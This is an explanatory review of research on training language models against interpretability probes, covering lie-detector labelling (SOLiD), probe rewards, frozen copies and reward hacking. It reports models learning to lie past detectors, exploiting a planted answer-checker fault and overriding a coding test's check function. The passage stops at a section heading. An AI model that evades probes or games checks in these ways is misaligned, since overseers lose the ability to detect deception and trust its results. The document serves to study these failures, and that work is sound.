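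Activations can also change because the policy changes. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a report on a small experiment, measured this in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on arithmetic, with no probe in the reward. Training changed the average weight matrix by only about 0.03%, but when the original and trained models processed the same correct solutions, their activations differed by up to about 25% in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size changed the deep activations roughly 100 times less. Changes like this may be why ordinary reinforcement learning can make existing probes less accurate.

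### What the model happens to sample

The critics' stronger argument is that a model can learn to evade the probe through the text it writes, even without a gradient through the probe. If the model samples a lie that the probe misses, and the lie gets a higher reward than the honest alternatives, reinforcement learning makes that lie more likely. Removing the gradient changes how training finds evasion, but evasion can still get the highest reward.

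One critic illustrates this with an unrealistically good probe, which misses a lie in only 1 of every 10,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing at least one missed lie, and a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten. Suppose that such a lie gets a higher reward than anything else the model writes, and that each round of training doubles its odds. After 14 rounds, it would make up more than half of the outputs. Real growth would be less regular, but a rare output can quickly become common once training starts to reinforce it.

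The critic adds that reinforcement learning already makes rare outputs common. Trained models solve mathematical problems that they might not have solved in 10,000 attempts before training, so it would be odd to rely for safety on an output being as rare as 1 in 10,000. On this view, good results with probe rewards may only show that the experimenters stopped training early. A reward term may also take longer than a loss penalty to remove the lies that the probe catches, which gives the model more time to come across lies that the probe misses.

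*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* begins from the same facts and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 attempts at a task as reward hacks. If the probe misses 5% of hacks and never flags honest work, fewer than one of the 16 unflagged attempts is a hack on average. Reinforcement learning selects among the attempts the model already makes, and at this stage most of the variation in probe scores comes from real differences in behaviour. Training should therefore reduce hacking much faster than it reduces the probe's accuracy.

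This describes the start of training well, but the proportions can change. Once the flagged hacks have disappeared, the reward favors neither the unflagged hacks nor honest work if both get the same amount. If the hacks get more, their share grows in every round, however small it was at first. As with the earlier table of rewards for honesty and evasion, the long-run result depends on the reward for each option, while the probe's accuracy mostly determines how long that result takes to appear. The essay also concedes that its reasoning would probably fail against a superintelligence that was actively trying to subvert the probe, since such a model's evasions would no longer be chance variation.

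The arithmetic experiment shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the model samples. The experimenter planted a fault in the answer checker so that it also accepted a particular wrong result. At first this had no effect, because the model never produced that result and so training could not reinforce it. The experimenter then made the fault easier to find, partly by including the wrong result in the prompt, and made the honest task harder. Within about five training steps, the share of answers that exploited the fault rose from 0 to 100%, and true accuracy fell from 64% to zero. In a further version, the checker also required written working, so the model could not simply copy the result. The model could still have written false working that led to the accepted wrong answer, but it almost never did, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

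These were single runs with one very small model, and the loophole was in the answer checker rather than in a probe. They still support both parts of the dispute. Reinforcement learning did not teach the model a strategy it never tried, but it needed only a few steps to make the model use a rewarded strategy every time. Larger models try a wider range of strategies, and longer training gives them more attempts, so the harmless outcome is weak evidence about frontier models.

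Some critics suspect that a reward term is worse for interpretability than a loss penalty. They argue that passing gradients through a probe might make only that probe unreliable, whereas reinforcement learning might teach the model a more general way to keep probes from firing. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by training two copies of the same model, one with each penalty, and then running probes on both that neither penalty had used.

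The rotation argument and the sampling argument are compatible because they concern different kinds of evasion. A reward term removes the direct push towards representation-level evasion and leaves the incentive for text-level evasion, in which the model keeps the bad behaviour but words its output to get a low probe score. A developer who uses a reward term should therefore check whether the activations have changed and also read samples of the text for bad replies with low scores.

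### Scoring on a frozen copy

Changes in the activations can still matter when no gradient passes through the probe. Suppose other training happens to change the activations for lies, so that the probe scores them at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The penalty for lying then almost vanishes, and training will bring the lies back if they get more reward than honest answers. Training would then reinforce lies that the probe misses, even though the activations did not change because of the probe.

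To prevent this, a developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Cundy and Gleave did with their lie detector. If h₀ stands for the copy's activations on the policy's reply, the reward becomes

R' = R − α·s(h₀)

For a given text, h₀ doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the second term in the full gradient, −α·E_y[∇s(h₀)], is zero and the standard policy gradient equals the full gradient. If the policy's activations rotate from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the copy's activations for the same text stay at (2, 1) and the score stays at 0.88.

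Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this arrangement at Goodfire to train a model to make fewer false claims. Goodfire's summary, also titled *Features as Rewards*, says that gradients cannot flow through the probes because they run on a frozen copy, so the student model learns to write tokens that score well rather than to produce activations that evade the probes. But the copy isn't needed to block the gradient, because ordinary policy-gradient training sends none through a reward probe even when the probe runs on the student itself. The copy does keep the score for a given text the same, however much the student's activations change.

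A frozen copy does nothing to prevent text-level evasion. Suppose the two texts with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are both lies and differ only in wording. Training will still make the second more likely, whether the scores come from the policy or the copy. Prasad and colleagues therefore also constrain the student's output to keep its text natural. They report that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the student than evading the probe, but say that further optimisation could change this.

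The copy also receives only the text. If the policy has learned during training that a claim is false and the copy still represents it as true, the policy can state the claim without raising the score. The problem is worse for a probe meant to detect motives. The policy may have a reason for its answer that the wording doesn't reveal, and the copy's activations show only how an earlier model processes that wording.

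| Where the score goes | Direct push to change activations for the same text | Can the policy gain if its activations change? | Direct incentive to reword bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss penalty on the policy's activations | Yes | Yes | No, if the texts are fixed |
| Reward term on the policy's activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward term on a frozen copy | No | No | Yes |

A frozen copy protects the reward, but the policy's own activations can still change for other reasons and may become unreadable to the probe. A developer who wants to use the same probe on the finished model therefore has to check that it still works there. Otherwise the developer must keep the copy and run every reply through it as well, which Prasad and colleagues note would double the number of parameters stored.

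### Rewards that leave beliefs alone

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by Steven Byrnes, describes a brain-like system with a different kind of separation, in which reward changes the system's desires but not the beliefs that the probe reads. Unlike a frozen copy, these beliefs remain in use and keep improving, because experience corrects them when a prediction is wrong.

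In his simplified version, desire is a weighted sum of beliefs, much like a linear probe. Each thought or plan is represented as a list of beliefs, and the weighted sum measures how attractive it is. To apply this to compassion, his example, suppose a person is considering leaving a distressed friend to get home early. Two beliefs represent this plan, "my friend will suffer" and "I will save time", each with the value 1. With desire weights of (0, 1), the plan scores 1, so it is attractive. If an innate reaction to the belief about suffering then supplies a negative reward, and learning changes the weights to (−3, 1), the plan scores −2 and the person stays.

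If reward could also change the beliefs, an easier solution would be for the person to set the first belief to zero, decide that the friend will be fine, and go home without feeling guilty. That would be the counterpart of representation-level evasion. Byrnes writes that "The loop doesn't close" in his system, meaning that only evidence about the friend changes the belief. The reaction therefore keeps receiving accurate information.

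The argument is about how the score is used, whatever method produces it. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes says the interpretability system could be a linear probe, or a team of researchers who study the activations for a week and then rate them for scheming from 0 to 10. Even the team's rating could become unreliable if it feeds into a reward that can reshape those activations.

Byrnes never claimed that the arrangement was completely safe, and people do find ways around their own reactions. In his example, some autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the response to eye contact, so overwhelming that they learn to avoid triggering them. They still understand when another person is angry, but that understanding now triggers the reaction only weakly or not at all.

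Byrnes acknowledged in his correction of 13 February 2026 that the sampling argument applies to this system too. He still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, because the reward cannot directly change the learned structure of the beliefs.

Byrnes doesn't extend the argument to language models because they have no such division. The same weights help represent what is true and determine what the model does, and a reinforcement learning update can change them all. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks the options from worst to best: gradients through the probe, a reward term, a reward term with a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation. But it predicts that the separation will be hard to achieve in any model that is first trained to predict text and then trained further.

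One reader of Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, a technique that restricts which parts of a network a given training signal can change. A developer could apply the probe's reward to the weights responsible for desires but not to those responsible for beliefs. The reader acknowledged that present models may not have such separate weights, and that it is unclear how to build a competitive model that does. Developers might have to impose the division from the start of training, and even then optimisation might undermine the probe in a more roundabout way.

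## Lie detectors in preference labelling

A developer can use a probe's scores only to decide which replies need careful checking, which influences the policy less directly than including the scores in the reward. Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this arrangement and called it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. The probe affects only the preference labels, but the policy can still be rewarded for lies the probe misses.

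The procedure assumes that cheap labellers, like the finance chief in the app example, prefer a lie when nothing exposes it, and that expensive labellers check the facts and prefer the truth. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt something like SOLiD to save on expensive labels, and they point out that giving ordinary labellers a deception alarm would be equivalent.

### From flags to preferences

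The experiment had five steps:

1. Fit the probe on 2,925 of the 65,000 conversations and choose its threshold on another 325. Together these make up the 5% of the data set aside for the probe.
2. Run the probe on both replies in each of 58,500 other conversations. Send flagged replies to the expensive labeller and the rest to the cheap one.
3. Use the labellers' scores to mark one reply in each pair as preferred.
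4. Fine-tune the original model on the preferred replies for one pass through the data. The result serves as the reference model for the KL penalty.
5. Train the policy, either with DPO directly on the pairs, or by fitting a reward model to the pairs and then using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an on-policy method that writes several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards.

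Cundy and Gleave kept the last 3,250 conversations for evaluation, in which another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the trained policy's replies were deceptive.

No people did any labelling. A formula stood in for both labellers, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The probability that the lie wins a comparison follows the same formula as in a reward model:

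P(lie preferred) = sigmoid(R_lie − R_truth)

An undetected lie is therefore preferred to the truth with probability sigmoid(1), or about 73%, and a detected lie with probability sigmoid(−2), or about 12%. The text of the 2025 paper gives 5% for a detected lie, which doesn't follow from these rewards. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Cundy and Gleave, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

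### Random lies and selected lies

Let p be the detector's true positive rate. A lie told at random, with no regard to whether the probe will catch it, earns −1 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns

−1·p + 2·(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, so lying at random has a higher expected reward only if the detector's true positive rate, p, is below 1/3. At p = 0.7, a random lie has an expected reward of −0.1. Yet Cundy and Gleave's GRPO training produced mostly deceptive models whenever p was below about 0.7.

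The calculation fails because the policy doesn't lie at random. The true positive rate describes lies that were already in the dataset, whereas a policy in GRPO writes its own and learns which ones succeed. Suppose it writes eight replies to a prompt, the number used in the experiment. Four are truthful and get a reward of 1 each, three are lies that the probe flags and get −1 each, and one is a lie that the probe misses and gets 2. The average reward is (4 − 3 + 2)/8, or 0.375. Relative to that average, each truthful reply scores +0.625, each flagged lie −1.375 and the missed lie +1.625. Training therefore reinforces the missed lie most strongly, even though the probe caught three of the four lies and the average reward for lying was −0.25. Once flagged lies become rare, training mainly compares truthful replies, which get 1, with missed lies, which get 2.

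If a share m of the policy's own lies escapes the probe, the average reward for a lie is 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1, which exceeds the reward for telling the truth when m is above 2/3. At p = 0.7, only 30% of the lies in the dataset escape, so the policy has to evade the probe much more often than that before lying is the better strategy. Some policies evidently learned to do this under GRPO, since the deceptive ones evaded their training detector with very high probability.

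These figures are approximate because the policy receives the output of a reward model trained on noisy pairwise choices, rather than the rewards 2, 1 and −1 themselves. A reward model that couldn't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones would learn only how often lies win, which is about 0.73 − 0.61p. This exceeds one half when p is below 0.38, so even for random lies the break-even point is slightly higher than 1/3.

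A more important consequence is that the policy can exploit the probe's errors only as far as the reward model has learned them. About 17,600 of the 58,500 pairs contain an undetected lie at p = 0.7, but fewer than 600 do at p = 0.99. Cundy and Gleave think having so few undetected lies helps to explain why accurate detectors led to honest models. SOLiD never removes the incentive to lie, so the best possible policy would still tell lies that the probe misses, but the reward model has too few examples of these lies to guide the policy toward them.

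Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a stronger reward model, trained on the true reward values instead of the choices. With it, the policy became honest only above a true positive rate of about 75%, compared with 60% to 70% with the ordinary reward model. The stronger reward model correctly recognised about 55% of the undetected lies at a true positive rate of 70%, and about 35% at 88%. Over the same range, the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. They doubt that such a modest change in the reward model could account for the whole drop. A tipping point may explain part of it, since lying becomes more rewarding than honesty once enough lies go undetected.

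If the procedure makes models honest because the reward model is too weak to learn which lies the detector misses, a company that improves its reward model will also need a better detector.

### GRPO and DPO compared

The untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already gave deceptive replies to about 22% of the prompts. Many of these prompts said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie, and in others the lie was innocuous. GRPO then sharply reduced or increased deception, depending on how many lies the detector caught. When the detector caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, 8 of 100 sampled replies from the trained policy were lies, compared with 93 of 100 when it caught 57%. The deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%.

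DPO kept the deception rate under 25% at realistic true positive rates, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. One policy, trained with an 82% detector, lied in 15 of 100 replies. DPO used the same prompts and preferences as GRPO, so the difference must come from the training method. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of replies per prompt, so it can learn how often lies are preferred overall but has little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

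One way to check this account is to calculate how often a policy would lie if it merely copied the overall preference for lies. With the correct figure of 12%, that rate falls from 73% for a detector that catches nothing to 12% for a perfect one, and is about 23% at a true positive rate of 82%. The DPO policy's lie rate of 15% is below this prediction, but much closer to it than GRPO's results are to the predictions for them. The DPO rate also changes smoothly with detector accuracy, as the account predicts.

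DPO is less impressive as a way to make models honest. It lowered the rate only modestly, from the original 22% to 15%, and much of its safety seems to come from its limited ability to optimize for any reward. A developer who needs the gains of on-policy training therefore can't avoid the problem just by switching to DPO.

### What the KL penalty holds in place

Cundy and Gleave varied the strength of the KL penalty in GRPO at two detector settings and found that it mattered more when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate near 70%, a weak penalty (a coefficient below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. As they strengthened the penalty, deception fell towards zero. At a true positive rate near 90%, the penalty made much less difference, presumably because the reward model had learned too little about undetected lies to push the policy strongly towards them.

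With very weak penalties, the policy also answered different prompts with variations on a single template. At the default coefficient of 0.1, its replies were varied and fluent, but GRPO still produced mostly deceptive models when the detector was poor, so fluent text does not guarantee honesty. Changing the penalty had no significant effect for DPO.

The KL penalty kept the text fluent and also preserved honesty, because it held the policy close to a reference model that mostly told the truth. But the reference model in SOLiD is also trained on the flawed labels. When the detector's true positive rate is 70%, about 30% of the preferred replies it trains on are lies. Cundy and Gleave were surprised to find that this hardly changed how often it lied. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues later ran their own version of the experiment, the original 8B model was deceptive in 30% of its replies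 under a stricter judge, and the reference model in 47%. A strong penalty towards that reference model would preserve a good deal of lying. A developer could avoid this by using a reference model that hasn't trained on the suspect labels, although that model would also lack anything else it could have learned from them.

It is unclear how strong a KL penalty developers can use in practice. Cundy and Gleave note that recent training of reasoning models uses increasingly low coefficients, since a strong penalty also restricts useful learning. Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training to hold the KL divergence at 0.15. This is twice the 0.075 reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, an open model, but they acknowledge that very aggressive reinforcement learning may exceed 0.15.

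### Lowering the threshold after training

A policy that evades a detector at one threshold may still be detectable at another. Cundy and Gleave examined the detector's scores for the policy that lied in 93 of 100 replies. Almost all of its lies scored below the threshold used in labelling, so they passed as honest. But many scored far above truthful replies, and a lower threshold would have caught them while also raising more false alarms.

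This makes sense because a lie just below the threshold earns the same reward as one far below it, so training does not reward lowering the score further. The probe's scores therefore retained information that its yes-or-no verdicts had lost. A developer who only counted flagged replies would miss it, but one who compared the full distribution of scores with that of known truthful replies would see that something had changed.

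A lower threshold helps less when lies are rare. The DPO policy's replies also had raised scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest replies. Cundy and Gleave therefore advise developers who use a detector in labelling to keep additional monitors out of the labelling process.

Both studies report scores from a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy's own activations might have revealed more. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked this by fitting a new probe to the activations of their trained 8B and 70B Llama policies. The rates of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between runs. The remaining lies were evidently hard for this kind of probe to detect in both the original model and the trained policy, which fits text-level evasion better than a shift in the policy's activations alone.

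### Larger models

It was unclear whether SOLiD would work better or worse in larger models. A probe can detect lies more easily in larger models, but larger models are also better reward models, which can learn more about the detector's mistakes. Cundy and Gleave trained models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters with GRPO and found no clear trend with size. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to 405B parameters in Meta's Llama-3 family and to 32B in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, using a variant of GRPO.

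Undetected deception fell from 34% of replies in the 1B Llama model to 14% in the 405B model when the detector's true positive rate was 99%. The 405B result comes from a single run, but the downward Llama trend holds without it at true positive rates of 80% and above, and is doubtful at lower rates. The trend was noisier in the Qwen family and was statistically significant only with accurate detectors.

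To make the runs comparable, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as "undetected" if its score was below 0.999, whatever threshold the labelling had used. In the earlier study that cutoff gave a true positive rate of only about 80%. The labelling used a much more sensitive setting, so the 14% can't be read as the share of replies that would get past it.

Part of the improvement also has little to do with the detector. Before any of this training, the smallest models were deceptive in around 80% of their replies and the largest in under 20%, partly because small models often make up facts that their instructions don't contain. Hollinsworth and colleagues used regression to separate two influences on the final deception rate: how often the reference model already lied undetected, and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to the truth. Both mattered, and in 12 of the 14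 experimental settings their effects were statistically indistinguishable. With less accurate detectors, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, but larger reference models started out more honest, which more than offset this. The regression can't establish causation because model size influences every variable in it.

The favourable trend may therefore depend on larger models continuing to start out more honest. If a future model had learned to deceive before this stage, the KL penalty would keep it close to a deceptive reference model, and a more capable reward model would make the problem worse.

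All of these rates depend on the judge. Cundy and Gleave asked GPT-4o for a verdict of truthful or deceptive, whereas the later study added a category for ambiguous replies and broadened the definition of deception to include misleading omissions. On the same 200 replies from a policy trained with a 70% detector, the older instructions gave a deception rate of 57.5% and the newer ones 74%. The verdicts differed on 33 replies, and a human reader who hadn't seen either verdict agreed with the newer one on 28. Cundy and Gleave's 2025 study therefore probably missed some of the deception in its policies' replies.

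### When the detector comes from other data

In practice a developer may have no reliable labels for the kind of conversation on which the model will train, and will have to fit the detector on something else. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two substitutes. MASK is a set of 1,000 examples in which the instructions put pressure on the model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts is a set of 612 plain statements, half of them false. The resulting policies were about as honest as with a detector fitted on the right data. The detectors, however, wrongly flagged many more truthful replies. In their summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give these false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90%:

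| Data used to fit the detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the training | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not tested |

The policies stayed honest because the experiment fixed the true positive rate. A worse detector needs a lower threshold to catch 90% of lies, so it also flags more truthful replies. In SOLiD the expensive labeller corrects those mistakes, so they increase the labelling bill but don't make the policy less honest. Suppose a developer labels 120,000 replies, of which 10% are lies. A Qwen detector with a false positive rate of 1.9% sends about 12,900 replies to the expensive labeller, while one with a rate of 67% sends about 83,000.

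A developer without good labels for the target data also can't easily tell which threshold gives a true positive rate of 90%. The experimenters could measure that rate on the training data because they knew which replies were lies. A threshold carried over from MASK might catch far fewer lies than expected, and the earlier results show that GRPO can train a model to evade a detector whose true positive rate is below 70%.

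A similar mismatch arises when a detector is fitted on one model's text and used to label another's. Frontier models wrote the replies in the original dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had the Llama models write truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts, and got the deceptive ones mostly by instructing the models to deceive. At high true positive rates, a detector fitted on the original replies wrongly flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful replies. A detector fitted on the model's own replies did much better. Developers who train on a model's own outputs therefore need to fit the detector on such outputs too.

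### Random checks and automatic rejection

SOLiD is worth its complications only if it beats spending the same labels on random checks. Cundy and Gleave give a formula for comparing the two. If a fraction f of replies are lies, the number of expensive labels is

n_train/f + n_total·(TPR·f + FPR·(1 − f))

where n_train is the number of lies needed to fit the detector, n_total is the number of replies to label, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The first term grows as lies become rarer, because labellers have to search through more replies to find enough examples.

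In one of the paper's cases, 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and a detector fitted on 300 examples catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Finding the examples takes 3,000 labels, and checking the flagged replies takes 15,000. If the developer spread those 18,000 labels at random, they would cover 15% of the replies, and a lie would earn an average reward of 2 − 3·0.15 = 1.55, more than the truth. (The paper gives 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) With the detector, a random lie earns an average of 2 − 3·0.8 = −0.4. The detector's advantage disappears when lies are common, because random checks then find many of them. The comparison also assumes that the policy hasn't learned to choose lies that the detector misses.

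A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged reply a reward of −1 without asking the expensive labeller. With 60,000 truthful and 60,000 deceptive replies, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expensive labels. But false positives then penalise honest replies, and Cundy and Gleave warned that they might also teach the reward model more about how the detector works. In their preliminary runs, deception rose again at true positive rates above 90%, mostly because of one policy at 95%.

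Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce that rise. SOLiD-Defer performed about as well as the full procedure, even when a detector fitted on MASK wrongly flagged roughly half of the truthful replies for the 8B model. They suggest that clearly honest replies may still have received better labels on average than doubtful ones, but they didn't test this. They are more cautious in their summary, where they make the good result conditional on a low false positive rate.

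### Lies of the model's own

Most of the lies in these experiments were written on instruction. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had the Llama models write their own replies, the models also produced some lies without being told to deceive. In the test data, these made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive replies from the 8B model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70B model. The detector almost always scored an instructed lie above the truthful reply to the same prompt. For uninstructed lies, its AUC was between 0.53 and 0.72, often close to chance. At its normal threshold, it flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model.

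Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because these lies are subtle and some of the replies disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version. Some may be closer to poor answers than to lies, which is the labelling problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda described. But if the labels are right, even a random lie would earn 2 − 0.27 = 1.73 in training at p = 0.09. That is more than the truth earns, so the policy wouldn't need to search for lies the detector misses.

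The dataset is also contrived, which makes the probe less necessary. Every lie contradicts or conceals something in the model's instructions, so another language model that reads those instructions can spot it, as GPT-4o did in the evaluation. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that such text monitors would outperform probes here. Probes would be most useful for lies that no reader of the conversation could detect, and neither study covers that case.

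The simulated labellers also follow a fixed rule, and every comparison pairs a truthful reply with a lie, whereas real preference data mostly compares replies that differ in usefulness, style and other ways at once. The dataset has no measure of how helpful a reply is, so the experiments can't show whether the honest policies became less useful. The later study didn't test general capabilities either. Neither study included reasoning models, whose long chains of thought might make deception harder for a probe to find but would also give a text monitor more to read. Preference learning is also becoming a smaller part of training as developers turn to reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests, where they can include a probe score directly in the reward.

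## Probe scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

When a probe's score is the reward, it applies to every reply the model writes in training, so a flaw in the probe has more chances to affect the model than it does in labelling. Three groups have published experiments with probe rewards since December 2025. The rewards reduced the unwanted behaviour in all three, but by very different amounts, and some training runs failed.

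### Goodfire's reward for correcting false claims

A hallucination is a false claim that a language model presents as fact. Finding one in a long answer usually takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every reply in reinforcement learning. Goodfire had a stronger model check for hallucinations once, trained probes to predict its judgments, and used the probes' scores as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Goodfire calls this method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

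Gemma wrote four long answers to each of about 21,000 factual questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million claims from the answers, looked each one up twice, and kept a verdict only if both attempts agreed. It labeled 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

Training then had four stages:

1. **Locate.** A probe goes through the answer token by token and marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
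2. **Classify.** A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. **Intervene.** Gemma sees the flagged claim in a separate conversation, which presents the answer as a student's work. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. **Grade.** One of two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimates the probability that the continuation resolved the error. This estimate is the core of the reward.

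During training, all four probes run on a frozen copy of Gemma. They are more complex than linear probes. Each combines activations from many tokens, and the probe that locates claims is a small four-layer network. Goodfire fitted the correction probe on about 489,000 graded corrections and the retraction probe on about 138,000 graded retractions.

The frozen copy also judges the text in the ordinary way. An unreadable or badly formatted continuation earns −0.2. A vague one earns nothing, and neither does one that refers to the fact-checking set-up or defends the flagged claim. Other corrections earn the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so Goodfire multiplies their score by 0.65. It also subtracts an adjustable amount λ from their score beforehand to keep them at about 40% of interventions:

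λ_new = λ_old + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)

Suppose the probe scores a retraction at 0.9 and λ is zero. The retraction earns 0.9 · 0.65 = 0.585. If 70% of the interventions in that step are retractions, λ rises by 0.06, and the same retraction then earns 0.546. The model therefore earns the most by giving the right answer if it can produce it, but otherwise it can still earn a good reward by retracting the mistake.

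### Where the 58% comes from

Goodfire reports that the finished system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The detailed results show that much of this reduction comes from running the probes while the model answers questions. Before training, about 17.5 of the 64 claims in an average answer were false.

- The trained model writes about 15.8 false claims when nothing interrupts it. This accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction.
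- If the system inserts each correction or retraction into the answer as the model writes it, the number falls to about 9.6. The model builds less on its earlier mistakes and seems to become more careful, which adds 35 points.
- The inserted text resolves about 3.1 of those 9.6 errors but also withdraws or miscorrects about 0.9 true claims. The net gain adds about 12.5 points.

The remaining rate is (9.6 + 0.9 − 3.1)/17.5, or 42% of the original. These figures use best-of-32 sampling. The model writes 32 candidate interventions, a majority vote determines the type, and the reward probe selects the best candidate of that type. When the system records the interventions separately instead of inserting them, the total reduction is 31%.

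The untrained model also improves by roughly 31% when the probes monitor it and the system inserts its interventions. According to Goodfire's own summary, the in-context effect alone is 24.9 points without reinforcement learning. Training on the probe scores added about 27 points to the 31 from monitoring and interventions, for a total of 58. Only 10 of those 58 points come from a change in how the model answers on its own.

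Supervised fine-tuning on the same graded interventions worked less well. In a single run, it gave a total reduction of 39.4% with inserted interventions and 9.6% without, and did not change the model's unaided hallucination rate.

The trained Gemma made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

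As a side effect, the trained model almost never defended true claims that the classifier wrongly flagged, while the untrained model defended them in 29% to 44% of cases. This is likely because defending a claim earned no reward, whether or not the claim was true. This side effect doesn't require the model to fool the probe. In about 3% of answers with inserted interventions, a mistaken intervention near the start also disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about a real Supreme Court case, the model denied knowing of it and then kept discussing and retracting it.

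### Cost and the state of the probes after training

Goodfire puts the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 training steps at about $3,800, and estimates that the same grading by Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The smaller figure excludes the cost of Gemini's verdicts on millions of claims, which the probes also needed. A developer who wanted to train a different behaviour would have to pay for new labels.

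A simpler alternative to probes is to ask Gemma to rate its own interventions from 1 to 10. Using probes to choose among 256 candidates resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the detected errors than using Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its ratings didn't reflect.

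Goodfire's probes worked about as well after training as before, which is the result that bears most directly on the Goodhart argument. Goodfire had the reward probes choose among candidate interventions using either the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's own. The chosen interventions resolved about 55% of detected errors in both cases, with a difference of less than one percentage point in each of three runs. The classification probe, whose score was never part of the reward, caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after.

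This is good evidence that 360 steps of training did not ruin the probes, but weaker evidence that they could still serve as an independent check. The test shows that a probe ranks candidates equally well on both sets of activations. But if the student had learned to write corrections that the probe scores too highly, the probe would do so on both sets. Only the outside grader could reveal this, and that grader was Gemini, whose verdicts the probes were trained to predict. A correction that Gemini wrongly accepts could therefore earn a high reward in training and count as a success in the evaluation. Goodfire checked samples by hand to guard against this. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of error, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Silico, a platform for changing models with interpretability tools.

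### A loophole in a programming test

Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, tested probe penalties on reward hacking, which a program can check for directly. They trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. A correct solution earned 3 points and proper formatting another 0.5. A flaw in the test software let the model replace the function that checks solutions by including its own version. The prompt gave the function's name but didn't mention the flaw.

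A reply counted as a hack if its solution passed the model's version of the check but failed the real tests. Before training, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of replies. When Wong and colleagues trained it without countermeasures, it found the flaw within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time on new problems.

Each countermeasure combined a monitor with a response to the replies it flagged. The monitor was either the real test result, a copy of that result with some labels flipped at random, a linear probe, or Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the reply as a judge. The response was either a 3-point penalty for each flagged reply or screening, which removed flagged replies from the update. Each combination had three runs of 200 steps.

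The probe read activations from layer 34 and had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out examples. Wong and colleagues fitted it on the original model's activations, using hacks written by models that had already learned to cheat. They included three loopholes so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising one type of prompt. No gradient passed through the probe during reinforcement learning.

With the penalty, none of the three runs learned to hack, and no run produced more than three hacks among roughly 51,000 replies. With screening, one of the three runs learned to hack. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* cites the experiment as a case in which a probe with about 80% accuracy removed hacking in every run, which is true of the penalty but not of screening.

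The 80% figure is the share of replies that the probe classified correctly during the penalty runs. Almost none of those replies were hacks, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms, at a rate of about 20%. The figure is therefore hardly any help in estimating how many hacks the probe would have missed. By contrast, the randomly altered monitor with 90% accuracy missed one hack in ten. With that monitor, the model learned to hack in one of three penalty runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

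Wong and colleagues note that the probe outperformed a more accurate monitor and suggest that it may detect precursors of hacking. A simpler possibility is that more of the probe's mistakes were false alarms, which do less harm than missed hacks. The Haiku judge fits this explanation. Its accuracy in training was only about 50%, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks and still gave protection when used as a penalty, although its false alarms meant that the model learned less programming.

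### How large a penalty has to be

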